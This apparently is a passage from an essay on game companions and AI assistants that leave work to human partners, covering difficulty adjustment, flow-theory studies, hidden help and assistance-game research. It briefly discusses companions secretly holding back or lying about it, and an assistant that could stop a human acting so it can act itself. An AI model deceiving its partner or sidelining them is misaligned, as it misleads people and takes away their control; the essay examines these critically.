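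In a chapter about intentional mistakes, the game developer Lars Lidén called making a game's AI worse on purpose "artificial stupidity". He wrote mostly about enemies, which should put up a good fight and then lose. For example, an enemy might miss with its first shot so that the player learns where it is and can respond. The mistake has to look natural, because beating an enemy that is obviously letting you win is not much fun.

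A companion can leave an enemy for the player by missing on purpose or by not shooting. A deliberate miss misleads the player about the companion's ability, because someone who sees Ellie miss an easy shot will conclude that she has bad aim. As in Hanabi, even a few moves that look irrational could lower the player's opinion of her. Naughty Dog avoided the problem by having Ellie waste her shots where the player couldn't see.

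A companion that declines to attack is more honest than one that misses on purpose, and it can more easily step in when the player is about to die. A companion that has been missing on purpose can also start hitting, but its sudden accuracy may reveal that the earlier misses were deliberate. The player may then wonder which of their victories they earned, which is a serious loss for a striving player, who plays for the sake of the struggle.

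But a companion that leaves the action to the player by standing and watching looks stupid or lazy. Ellie's indecisive animation addresses this by showing the player why she isn't firing. The Omit bot in the target game avoided the problem by going after a different target, but a companion can do that only if there is another target worth pursuing.

The measures in these games mix the two approaches with others that are neither.

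| Measure | How it limits the companion | What a player might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ellie fires less often | She declines some shots | Pauses, which the indecisive animation helps explain |
| Ellie shoots at enemies that don't exist | She pretends to take part | Nothing, as long as she is off-screen |
| Allies in earlier Naughty Dog games do fake damage | They act, but with a handicap | Enemies survive more hits than they should |
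| *Left 4 Dead* bots never use Molotovs | They decline one kind of action completely | Bots never start fires |
| *Left 4 Dead* bots have simulated aim and reaction times | They have limits like a person's | Delays and misses that seem human |
| Enemies overlook Ellie when she runs ahead | It doesn't, because the enemies change instead | A guard fails to see her in plain sight |

It is hard to say whether a bot with simulated aim is holding back. If its aim is no better than a person's, it doesn't miss on purpose, although its programmers could have made it more accurate. A player is unlikely to feel cheated by its misses, because the bot plays as well as its aim allows.

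### A sidekick that knew the answer

All these rules assume that players want to do the interesting part themselves. An experiment by Cerny (2015), in *Sarah and Sally*, partly supports that assumption. A good sidekick is hard to program because it has to model what the player is trying to do and plan how to cooperate. Cerny avoided both problems by designing a cooperative game of jumping and puzzles that looks much like others of its kind. People find its puzzles fairly hard, but a program can easily find the optimal solution.

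The survey had 28 responses from people who had played the game online. They reported that the sidekick was likeable and helpful, but that they enjoyed the game more when they could control the sidekick themselves. Cerny concludes that the AI's quality is not the only obstacle to enjoying a game with an AI sidekick.

This makes sense if people play puzzle games to solve puzzles. A sidekick that already has the solution does part of the solving, even if it behaves politely. But someone who controls both characters also has more to do and never has to wait for the other one or guess its next move. They might have enjoyed that just as much in a game with no puzzles. A comparison with a sidekick that had the solution but waited for the player to find it would help separate these explanations.

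The sample is small and self-selected. The participants chose to play an online puzzle game and then answer questions about it, so they may like solving things by themselves more than most players do. The experiment therefore can't show how common the preference is, but it does show that a group of players can like a teammate, find it useful, and still prefer to do its job themselves.

### Teammates that take spoken orders

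Some newer teammates use language models, so a player can tell them what to do. The South Korean company Krafton is developing one for *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, a shooter in which players search an island for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. KRAFTON (2025) presented PUBG Ally as a "co-playable character" that uses a small language model on the player's device to talk and cooperate with players. A two-week public test called Ally Duo began on June 17, 2026.

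GamesBeat reports that Ally is designed to move and collect items with minimal delay. For decisions such as strategy, it considers more of the situation, including its conversation with the player. This split makes sense for speed, but partners care about some of the quick actions too. A player running toward a rifle, for example, will notice if a teammate takes it first. If a teammate's fast system collects items without input from the slower one, it needs its own rule about leaving things for the partner.

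Such a rule is also harder to guarantee than it was in *Left 4 Dead*, where survivor bots never throw Molotovs because their program doesn't allow it. In an interview on the blog of NVIDIA, which supplies some of Ally's technology, two of Ally's developers discuss tuning a system that can behave differently in the same situation. A language model instructed to leave the best weapons to the player may usually do so but occasionally take one. Developers who want certainty would have to block the action in ordinary code, outside the model.

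Krafton's chief AI officer, Kangwook Lee, called the test "an early step" and said the company would use players' feedback to improve Ally. Statements like these, from companies promoting a product, show what the developers intended, but they are not evidence that players found Ally considerate or even wanted it to be.

The French company Ubisoft has a similar project called Teammates, which it describes as its first playable research project with generative AI (Ubisoft, 2025). The player is a resistance fighter searching an enemy base for five missing team members. Engadget's *Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates* describes three AI characters. Pablo and Sofia are robots that are physically present in the game and respond to commands, and Jaspar is an assistant that knows the game's story and can adjust its settings.

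Unlike Jaspar, which runs on a language model alone, Pablo and Sofia still depend heavily on traditional programming. In GamesBeat's *Ubisoft’s ‘Teammates’ demo showcases the future of AI NPCs*, Xavier Manzanares, who directs Ubisoft's work on generative AI in gameplay, explains that they can shoot, take cover and follow the player in the usual way. These abilities come from action trees, branching sets of rules that programmers write in advance. The language model adds information that the trees lack, such as what the player wants. Because the trees control what the robots physically do, they are a natural place for Ubisoft's designers to set hard limits.

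Voice commands mainly serve players who want to make the decisions. The Express Tribune's *Ubisoft brings new depth to gaming* (2025) describes a member of the team calling out, "Pablo, Sofia, attack that enemy!" The person giving that order decides the plan, but a companion may get the kill. A player who wants to do the shooting needs to be able to tell Pablo to hold fire or leave the last enemy alone. It also helps if Pablo remembers this in the next room, so the player doesn't have to repeat it before every fight.

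A few hundred people were trying Teammates in a closed test when Ubisoft announced it. GamesBeat mentions "growing pains" that the company was already working on. Players can talk to these teammates, which is an advantage over Ellie, who can't find out that a particular player would like more help. But this only helps if players know what they want and think to say it during a gunfight.

### One designer's guess for every player

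Naughty Dog had to decide how often Ellie should fire, and the same rate affects players differently depending on their skill. Suppose a companion kills three enemies a minute. A player who kills six a minute gets two-thirds of the kills and will feel like the leader of the pair. A beginner who kills 1.5 a minute gets only a third and may feel that the companion is doing the fighting. Lowering the companion's rate enough to give the beginner most of the kills would leave the expert with a companion who hardly does anything, and would make the game harder for the beginner, who needs the most help.

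Adjusting the rate to each player's skill would not suit everyone, because equally skilled players can want different things. An essay on the website Game Developer describes two common styles of play in shooters. "Expeditious" players are in a hurry. They spend less time killing enemies than gaining ground and don't worry much about saving resources. "Meticulous" players move slowly, make sure they leave nothing behind them, and try to do the most damage with the least ammunition. A companion who cleared the way would probably delight expeditious players, but meticulous players would feel that it was playing the game for them.

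The essay suggests letting players choose a stance that tells the companion which style to support. This is better than guessing one style for everyone, and unlike the agent that Gao and colleagues trained, it needs no machine learning. But the designers still have to guess what each stance should mean, and players don't necessarily keep to one. Someone might rush through three corridors to reach a powerful enemy and then want to fight it alone, in which case they would have to remember to change the setting before the fight.

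## Adjusting difficulty and help to the player's skill

Naughty Dog gave every player the same Ellie, but a game can also change how strong a companion is during play. This is a form of dynamic difficulty adjustment, in which the game repeatedly measures how the player is doing, compares the result with a target, and changes a setting to bring the two closer. The setting is usually something like the number of enemies or the supply of health packs, but it can also be how much of the work a teammate does.

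### Predicting when a player will run out of health

*AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* describes Hamlet, an early system that Hunicke and Chapman built into the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*. It is designed to detect when a player is "flailing", meaning that she keeps getting into situations she doesn't have enough health and ammunition left to get through.

Hamlet keeps track of how much health the player loses from moment to moment. If she loses μ on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ, then her total loss over the next t moments roughly follows a bell curve with mean tμ and standard deviation σ√t. The chance that she runs out is the chance that this total exceeds her current health, z:

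P(shortfall) = 1 − Φ((z − tμ) / (σ√t))

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

In one of Hunicke and Chapman's examples, a player meets four enemies with 45% health. Suppose she has been losing 2 points of health a second, with a standard deviation of 5 (both numbers are invented). Over the next 20 seconds she can expect to lose 40 points, give or take 22, so her chance of running out of health is about 41%. A health pack worth 25 points reduces that to about 9%. If Hamlet instead makes the enemies less accurate, so that she loses 1.5 points a second with the same spread, the chance falls only to about 25%.

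The formula assumes that one hit doesn't make another more likely a moment later. In a firefight it often does, because a player caught in the open gets hit several times in a row. Hamlet will therefore tend to underestimate the danger to a player who seems reasonably safe.

When Hamlet predicts a shortfall, it can change things the player is already dealing with, such as the accuracy of the enemy shooting at her, or things she hasn't met yet, such as the next group of enemies. The first kind of change works quickly and predictably, but she may see an enemy suddenly behave differently. Changes to things she hasn't met yet are easier to hide, but their effect is less certain. Hunicke and Chapman also planned to give each intervention a cost, based partly on how often the player had died and how often Hamlet had already intervened.

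One example policy for Hamlet, the "comfort zone", keeps the player at a target of around 50% health, with occasional swings to 25% or 75%. Another, the "discomfort zone", is for more experienced players and has the player fighting back from 15% or 20% most of the time. Hamlet can measure how close a player is to dying but not how close she would like to be, so someone still has to choose the target.

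### Peaks and pauses in *Left 4 Dead*

The AI Director, which sends zombies after the survivors in *Left 4 Dead*, is designed to alternate between intense combat and quieter periods. Booth explains that constant combat tires players and long quiet periods bore them. The Director therefore estimates each survivor's "emotional intensity". The estimate rises when zombies injure the survivor, in proportion to the damage. It also rises when the survivor becomes incapacitated or a zombie dies nearby, and closer deaths raise it more. It falls over time, except while zombies are attacking that survivor.

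The Director uses the highest of the four survivors' estimates. It sends zombies at full strength until that number passes a threshold, and for three to five seconds afterward. It then stops sending mobs and waits for the number to drop, which gives the players time to finish the fight they are in. After that, they get 30 to 45 seconds of relative calm, or less if they move on quickly, and the cycle starts again. Boss monsters are not affected by this cycle.

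Because the Director uses the highest estimate, one struggling player gets the whole team a rest, and a stronger player who wants more zombies has to wait. The estimate is also a guess about a player's feelings, based on events that may have little to do with what that player is doing. Booth's description counts a zombie's death near the player but doesn't specify who must kill the zombie, so someone standing next to a bot that does all the shooting might appear to be having an intense time.

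### Making the teammate's share the setting

The same loop can control a companion. One simple rule is

new share = old share + k × (target − observed)

where the share is the fraction of enemies the companion tries to kill, the target and observed values are the player's success rates, and k determines how strongly the game reacts.

Suppose the designers want players to win 70% of their fights, and a player has won 5 of the last 10. The companion's share of the enemies is 30%, and k is 0.5. The share rises by 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.10, to 40%, so in a fight against ten enemies the companion attacks four instead of three. If the player then wins 9 of the next 10 fights, the share drops back to 30%.

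But ten fights is a small sample. A player who wins 70% of fights in the long run will still win five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time by chance. The companion would then take over at least another tenth of the fighting from someone who was already doing as well as the designers wanted. Judging by 40 fights would make a mistake that large very unlikely, but the companion might need a whole evening of play to respond to a player who really was struggling.

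A more basic problem is that raising the player's success rate and raising their share of the action can require opposite changes. The beginner in the earlier example kills 1.5 enemies a minute, while the companion kills three. The table shows a fight against 18 enemies as the companion slows down.

| Companion's kills per minute | Beginner's share of the kills | Length of the fight |
|---|---|---|
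| 3 | 33% | 4 minutes |
| 1.5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 0.75 | 67% | 8 minutes |

A longer fight gives the enemies more time to hurt the beginner, so a loop designed to increase wins will speed the companion up. A loop designed to give the beginner most of the kills will slow it down, and the game can't do both with only one setting.

A second setting avoids this problem. If enemies die in half as many hits, both fighters kill twice as fast. With the slowest companion in the table, the beginner then gets 67% of the kills, and the fight lasts only four minutes. Only designers who control the whole game can make this change, just as only they can make enemies overlook Ellie. A programming assistant, for example, can't make a bug easier to fix, so it has to trade some of its partner's success for a larger role for the partner, or the reverse. It can't tell from the partner's skill alone which they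 would prefer.

### Is a well-matched challenge really the most enjoyable?

Many designers choose their targets with flow theory in mind. Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for the enjoyment people report during challenging activities. According to the theory, people enjoy an activity most when the challenge matches their skill, and get bored if it is too easy and frustrated if it is too hard. Enjoyment plotted against difficulty should therefore form an upside-down U. Hunicke and Chapman designed Hamlet to keep players in the "flow channel" between boredom and frustration.

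Some evidence supports the theory. Lomas, Patel and colleagues, in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, describe a large study of online chess by Csikszentmihalyi and Sami Abuhamdeh. Players enjoyed games most when their opponent was rated somewhat, but not much, higher than they were. They also enjoyed close games, whoever won. But opponents were not assigned at random, and people who seek out stronger opponents may be the ones who enjoy a challenge.

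Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, tested a game that adjusted its time limit to the player's performance. They asked 42 people to score at least 300 points in a shooting game that appeared to last 90 seconds. For 22 of them, the clock secretly ran faster when they were doing well and slower when they were doing badly, so a round could last from 72 to 108 seconds. These players scored an average of 121 on a questionnaire about immersion, compared with 113.5 for those with a normal clock. The difference was moderate and unlikely to be due to chance.

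The adjustable clock also prevented very low scores. The lowest score with it was 258 points, compared with −106 with the normal clock. Players who scored more tended to be more immersed, so the clock may have increased immersion partly by sparing players a miserable round. That can't easily explain why players who got less time were about as immersed as those who got more, but there were only 9 players with less time and 10 with more.

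Larger experiments have given the theory less support. In 2013, Lomas and colleagues reported on a math game in which players hit ships and submarines by estimating positions on a number line. Bigger targets are easier to hit because the estimate can be less accurate. The researchers randomly assigned target sizes in 10,478 sessions, mostly during school hours, and measured how long people chose to keep playing.

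| Target size | Success rate | Average number of estimates | Average time played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29% | 12.6 | 61 seconds |
| Medium | 43% | 14.6 | 67 seconds |
| Large | 63% | 17.0 | 72 seconds |

People played easier games longer, with no sign of the upside-down U. A 63% success rate is not high enough to be boring, so the researchers suspected that they had seen only the harder half of the curve. In a second experiment with about 70,000 players and targets covering up to 40% of the line, people still played easier games longer in almost all cases. They also learned most slowly from the versions they played longest, so a teammate tuned to maximize play time could hinder a partner who wants to learn.

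A later paper, *Is difficulty overrated?*, may explain some of the disagreement. In one of its experiments, with 10,472 sessions, some players chose their own level of difficulty and others got one at random. Moderately difficult levels were the most motivating for players who chose, while the easiest levels were the most motivating for those who didn't. This may be partly because keen players are more likely both to choose a moderate level and to keep playing. People may also like a challenge more when they have chosen it. Flow theory doesn't by itself predict this, but Suits's definition of a game, which includes voluntary obstacles, might lead one to expect it.

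The same paper reports that suspense in close games increased motivation. A loop that keeps matches close might therefore motivate players mainly through suspense rather than by matching their skill. If so, it could be worthwhile for an AI teammate to help a losing side catch up even when the player's overall success rate is already on target.

Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023) tested the theory more directly in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*. They built a two-player tactical game with an AI opponent whose strength they could control relative to each player's. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one works. How well the opponent matched the player had no detectable effect on engagement or enjoyment.

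Players might not have felt the difference, since a game's objective difficulty, meaning how likely a player of a given skill is to succeed, can differ from its subjective difficulty, meaning how hard it seems to them. In Denisova and Cairns's experiment, the clock changed how hard it was to reach 300 points, but the two groups rated the challenge about the same. Deterding and Cutting (2023), in *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, studied this in 309 people playing a game similar to Go against an AI. The actual balance between difficulty and skill affected how balanced the game seemed to players but not what they did, so a failure to perceive the balance can't alone explain the missing effect on behavior.

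Constant matching also has a drawback for anyone who plays to get better. If a companion always adjusts its help so that the player wins 70% of fights, a beginner will still be winning 70% a year later. They may have improved a great deal, but they can't see this in their results unless the game also displays how much less help they now need.

On this evidence, designers have little reason to assume that a 50% or 70% success rate is best for everyone. There is more support for letting players choose their own target rate, although they may not know what to choose.

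### Easier opponents in *PUBG*

In 2020, *PUBG: Battlegrounds* began adding bots to some matches so that weaker players would have opponents they could beat. Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu studied the effects in *Interlopers or Catalysts?*. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026), players spent about 50% more time in the game after the bots arrived, and team play rose by about 28%.

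The researchers had records for 3,798 people from December 2019 to August 2020. They compared how each person's habits changed after first meeting bots with how habits changed over the same period among people who played only in all-human matches. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between the two groups and events that affect both equally. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) reports that people who met bots played 16.7% more games a week and spent 49.3% more time playing. They played 8.8% more games with friends and spent 27.7% more time with them, so the 28% increase in team play refers to time, not the number of games.

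These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the researchers' main method has trouble with weeks in which somebody didn't play, and such weeks seem to make up more than half of the data. *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* reports a different method that handles those weeks better and gives an increase of 78.1% in games instead of 16.7%. A third calculation gives increases of a quarter of a game and two and a half minutes a week. These are averages over everybody in the sample, including people who didn't play that week, so two and a half minutes can look small next to a 50% increase in play time.

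Timing is also a problem, because people can first meet a bot only in a week when they play, which makes that week unusually active by definition. The proportion of games played with friends rose by 33 percentage points in that first week and was 8 to 11 points higher in the weeks that followed, which is a better guide to the lasting effect. The researchers checked for many other explanations, such as the pandemic and shorter waiting times, and the effect remained positive. The bots probably made people play more, but it is hard to know how much more.

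The increase in play time doesn't show that the bots gave people the kind of game they wanted. The bots are so weak that 92.5% of the people in the sample typically killed opponents from farther away than the bots did. That gave a relaxing game to people who wanted one, but people who wanted to beat other people may also have played more, only because they mistook bots for people. Play time doesn't distinguish between these two groups. Players who care whether their opponents are human can choose modes without bots, but only if they realize how many of their opponents are bots.

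Interviews come closer to showing what players wanted. The researchers asked ten players whether they would be more inclined to continue after several matches with kills or several without any. Unsurprisingly, all ten said with kills, but one explained that without them they felt they weren't contributing much to the team. Mayer and colleagues inferred a similar wish to contribute from the target-catching game. Another player liked matches with bots because they could try out strategies with friends without worrying about mistakes. Adjusting help by success rate might suit this player badly, since someone who is experimenting will lose more often and get help they don't need.

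According to an article on Game Developer, however, European and American players find bots in battle royale games, *PUBG*'s genre, too easy and get little sense of accomplishment from beating them.

The study also provides little evidence about helpful teammates. Weaker opponents let the player do more of the killing, but a strong bot on the same team might make the player feel less useful.

### Secret help

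Designers usually try to hide these adjustments. Hunicke and Chapman wanted Hamlet to work "as seamlessly as possible", because visible changes can break the illusion that the game world is real. Lecture slides from HKU, a Dutch arts university, list three basic requirements, one of which is that players can't perceive the adaptation process.

Yang gives a further reason in the George Mason article. The researchers think the *PUBG* bots worked because players took their wins as a sign that they were getting better. An obviously artificial opponent would make those wins feel less valuable. This is a serious argument because beginners who believe they are improving may keep playing until they have improved, and the article reports that weaker players did get better over time.

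Adjustment may not have to be secret to be enjoyable. *Study Says Gamers Can't Tell "Adaptive AI" From a Placebo*, an article from The Escapist, describes an experiment in which researchers told people that a game included an AI that adapted to their skill. There was no such AI, and the game was the same one they had played before, but they still praised the AI. One said that it "seemed to present me with resources as needed." A larger experiment with a control group gave the same result. So being told about help doesn't necessarily spoil a game, and can even make it seem better.

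The placebo experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its players received no help and so never had to consider that a win might not have been entirely their own. It also shows why disclosure is difficult to study. People who are told that a game adapts may report a better experience because they expect one. Denisova and Cairns hid their clock partly for this reason, and none of their participants reported noticing it. They acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened if people had known, and suggest that players who discovered the adjustment over repeated play might feel "short changed".

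Whether secret restraint is dishonest depends on what the partner believes and cares about. If the friend in Suits's labyrinth story secretly cut a door in the paper wall, the man would walk out believing he had found the way himself. He might be just as happy as if he had, but he wanted to solve the labyrinth and didn't. Worse, he can't object, because he doesn't know about the door. A companion that secretly holds back until its partner gets the final kill treats a striving player much the same way, though someone who only wants an exciting evening loses much less.

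A secret adjustment can also lead to bad decisions. A player who wins 70% of fights while a companion quietly does 40% of the work may conclude they are ready for a harder level or a match against strong opponents. This matters more outside games. A learner driver whose car silently corrects half their steering errors might think they are ready to drive alone.

Defenders of hidden help usually argue that players know games are full of tricks and agree to them by playing. That is reasonable for a fake sound of gunfire, which affects only the atmosphere, but much less so for help that changes what a win means, because players can't really agree to a companion letting them win if they don't know companions do this.

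Designers could avoid most of the deception without announcing every adjustment as it happens. *PUBG* already partly does this. Its players know that some matches include bots, and although they usually can't recognize the bots during a match, they can identify them afterward in the match records. A game with an adaptive companion could similarly tell players at the start that the companion adjusts to them, let them turn this off, and show afterward how much of the fighting it did. This would preserve the illusion during the fight, when it matters most. Some players would enjoy their wins less after reading the record, but they could choose not to read it.

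Complete secrecy about holding back is harder to defend when a companion can answer questions. Players can ask a teammate like PUBG Ally, unlike Ellie, whether it missed on purpose or let them have the last kill, so its developers have to decide whether it should admit to holding back, refuse to answer, or lie.

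## Inferring what kind of help a partner wants

A game that adjusts only to skill will treat two equally skilled players the same, even if one wants to get past a puzzle and the other wants to solve it alone. A teammate could instead use what its partner says and does to estimate what they want.

### The assistance game

Researchers often model this as an assistance game, in which a human and an AI share one reward but only the human knows at the start what it depends on. Much of the later work builds on the definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). At each step the game is in a state s, which describes the situation, such as where everyone is standing. The human takes an action a_H, the AI takes an action a_R (R for robot), and both receive the same reward:

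R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The game then moves to a new state, and the players try to maximize their discounted reward. θ stands for the hidden reward parameters, which describe what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the AI starts with only a prior, which gives each possible value of θ a probability. The AI updates these probabilities as it sees what the human does. It gets no separate reward for learning θ, but knowing what the human wants lets it earn more shared reward.

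θ often describes a result, such as the tests that a piece of software has to pass, but nothing in the definition requires this. The two players' actions enter the reward separately, so the reward can depend on who does what. In the obstacle task, it could be 1 when the agent gets the coin and 1 + θ when the partner does, with θ equal to 1 for a partner who wants to fetch it and 0 for one who doesn't care. If the agent needs four steps and the partner six, taking the coin is worth 0.857, as before. Leaving it is worth 0.774 × (1 + p), where p is the probability that this partner wants to fetch it. The agent should therefore leave the coin whenever p is above about 0.11. An agent with a fixed bonus for the partner's coins leaves them to everyone, but this one would start taking them once it was fairly sure that its partner didn't care.

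*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) includes a person's preferences about who does what in a game for a human and a robot. The reward is the sum of three parts: one for completing the task, one for the actions the human prefers to do personally, and one for the actions that suit the robot. The robot knows everything except the part for the human's preferences. For example, someone emptying a dishwasher may want to handle the glasses and leave the silverware to the robot.

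If a person doesn't want a robot to touch the glasses because they don't trust it with fragile things, that is an outcome preference, and it may disappear once the robot has proved careful. Until then, the robot can leave the glasses alone without knowing the reason.

The human's part of this reward depends only on the human's own actions. It can represent a wish to unload the glasses, but not a wish that the teammate keep quiet about the answer to a puzzle, which concerns the teammate's actions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The general assistance game doesn't have it, because its reward depends on both players' actions.

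### What a refused hint can reveal

Suppose a player has spent several minutes on a puzzle that the AI teammate could finish immediately. Based on experience with other players, the teammate estimates a 0.3 probability that this player is "hands-on", meaning they want to solve the puzzle alone. The table shows the value of each choice to each kind of partner. All the numbers are invented.

| Teammate's choice | Results-first partner | Hands-on partner | Expected value with a prior of 0.3 |
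|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the puzzle | 10 | −4 | 5.8 |
| Wait | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |

The teammate should finish the puzzle, because finishing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) = 5.8, while waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2.

Now suppose it offers a hint first, and the partner refuses. Hands-on partners refuse hints with probability 0.8 and results-first partners with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives

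P(hands-on | refusal) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

With this new probability, waiting is worth 6.5 and finishing only 1.2, so the teammate should wait.

The two choices are equally good when the probability of a hands-on partner is one third. The teammate started just below that, so its first decision was close. If a designer had valued a spoiled puzzle at −7 instead of −4, the teammate would have waited from the beginning. A designer still has to choose this value, and the teammate's behavior can depend on it as much as on the inference.

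The partner accepts a hint with probability 0.62. If they accept, the probability that they are a hands-on partner drops to about 0.10, and the teammate can finish the puzzle with some confidence. Averaged over both answers, offering a hint first is worth 7.8 points, 2 more than finishing immediately. This ignores any effect of the hint itself. The teammate should therefore offer the hint unless the interruption would be worse for the partner than losing 2 points.

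### Building a house from a hidden plan

A table can list two types of partner, but most tasks have far too many possible values of θ to list. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft. Here θ is the plan of the finished house, which the person can see but the assistant can't. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further away.

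The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing because most of its early blocks were wrong and lost it points. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the human wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level.

AssistanceZero has a neural network that takes in everything both players have done so far and predicts which type of block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The network also suggests promising actions for the assistant and estimates the remaining reward. The assistant then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures before choosing an action. In each one, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws a likely human action from the network's predictions, and works out what the building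 would look like. Since the assistant isn't given the plan, the search averages the reward over possible plans. The assistant favors the actions that the search tried most often, and the network learns from the results.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a human model, a program that behaves like a human partner. After five minutes, real people had built 42% of a house, while models that simply maximized reward had built at least 96%. Assistants trained with those models did worst. The best model, which combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people, had built 44%. The table shows how this simulated human did with different assistants. "Actions" is the number of blocks the simulated human placed or broke.

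| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts and copies what a human builder would do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build the same house several times. After one practice build, each person built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated an expert, and with a human expert, in varying order. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones.

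This is strong evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what people do. But a correct block earns 1 point whoever lays it, and θ contains only the plan, so the experiment doesn't test whether the assistant can recognize that someone wants to build. An assistant that left the roof to someone who was looking forward to building it would score worse on the main measure of success, which is fewer human actions. The participants were probably glad to do less, since they were building a house they hadn't chosen, for the fifth time by the end.

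An assistant with this reward could also misread someone who breaks a correct wall because they want to build it themselves. The assistant could not represent that reason, so it would probably conclude that the wall was in the wrong place and might tear down the rest.

The researchers could add a second hidden quantity to θ that represents how much the partner values laying each block personally. The assistant would then have to infer that too, and would need a human model whose behavior depends on it. The researchers do recognize the danger of an assistant taking over. In one attempt to make the standard algorithm work, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn in a footnote that this could lead an assistant to stop the human from acting so that it can act instead.

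### Simulated partners with tastes of their own

An earlier method gave simulated partners a wider range of preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) described a problem with training an agent alongside varied simulated partners, which was that they had different habits but all wanted a high score. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, onion soup is the quickest way to score because the tomatoes are farther away, so every simulated partner made onion soup, and so did the agent. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent put onions in it, which made it worthless.

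Their solution, hidden-utility self-play, gives simulated partners secret rewards of their own:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ records whether a certain event happens, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Each w is a randomly chosen weight for how much this partner likes or dislikes that event. The researchers train many such partners, keep those that behave differently from each other, and add some ordinary partners trained to get a high score. They then train the final agent with partners drawn from this group.

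When a scripted partner only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278, while agents trained by the older methods scored between 16 and 23. Sixty volunteers also first played freely with the agents and ranked them by how much they assisted. They ranked the new agent highest by a clear margin. It was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone else had started.

However, the final agent still trains on the game's own score. Once its partner has started a tomato soup, the agent helps because a finished soup is worth more than a ruined one, not because the partner likes tomatoes. If a simulated partner loves delivering soup, the agent has no reason to leave deliveries to that partner when it can deliver faster itself. Training with such partners usefully teaches an agent to predict what they will do and work around it, but the agent respects their wishes only when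 doing so raises the score.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) also uses simulated people with different preferences, but here the preferences are about the help itself. A language model plays the users, and an assistant learns from them when to stay silent and when to step in. It then adjusts to its actual user through feedback. The simulated users in effect supply the assistant's prior, like the 0.3 in the puzzle example. If the language model plays people who are more eager for help than real ones, the assistant will at first step in too often and have to learn from each new user to do it less.

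### Where the inference goes wrong

The basic difficulty is that people who want different things can behave in exactly the same way, as in Suits's labyrinth story. Yu and colleagues likewise found that different secret rewards often produced the same behavior. This was a minor problem for them, and they discarded the duplicates. It is a bigger problem for a teammate that has to infer wishes from behavior, because it cannot distinguish two wishes that lead to the same actions, however long it watches.

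Slow progress is especially ambiguous, because the partner may be struggling or enjoying themselves. In *The Frustrometer*, Ellemose, Wanner and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 people using interactive charts to answer questions about movies, and trained a neural network to detect when someone was stuck. It was right about 70% of the time. Mouse and eye movements were the most useful signals, while heart rate and sweating helped little.

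That accuracy would be a problem for a teammate that steps in whenever the detector flags a player as stuck. Suppose players are stuck 20% of the time, and the detector is right 70% of the time whether or not they are stuck. It will then flag players correctly in 14% of moments (0.2 × 0.7) and wrongly in 24% (0.8 × 0.3), so nearly two-thirds of its flags will lead the teammate to interrupt someone who is doing fine.

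Even if a teammate could detect perfectly when its partner is stuck, it would not know from that alone whether to help. Ellemose and colleagues describe being stuck as a spectrum from "comfortably stuck", when a person may find the task a positive challenge, to "truly stuck", when they may give up. Striving players probably spend much of a good puzzle comfortably stuck, and a teammate that helps them then takes away the challenge they wanted.

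Human experts find this difficult too. *Howzat?* (2024), a paper about hints for beginning programmers, describes research in which teachers disagreed about when to step in. Early help saves students from confusion and wasted work, but waiting gives them a chance to struggle productively. In a follow-up study, experts sometimes cited the same reason, one for stepping in and another for holding back. Designers who want an AI teammate to copy experts' timing would therefore first have to decide which experts to copy.

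A teammate's inferences also depend on its model of the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. In the puzzle example, a refused hint is informative only because results-first partners rarely refuse. If they refuse as often as hands-on partners do, perhaps because the hint appeared while they were busy, a refusal reveals nothing about which kind of partner the teammate has, and it should still finish the puzzle. Treating a second refusal as independent evidence would raise the probability of a hands-on partner from 63% to 87%, which is far too confident if the partner refused both hints for the same reason.

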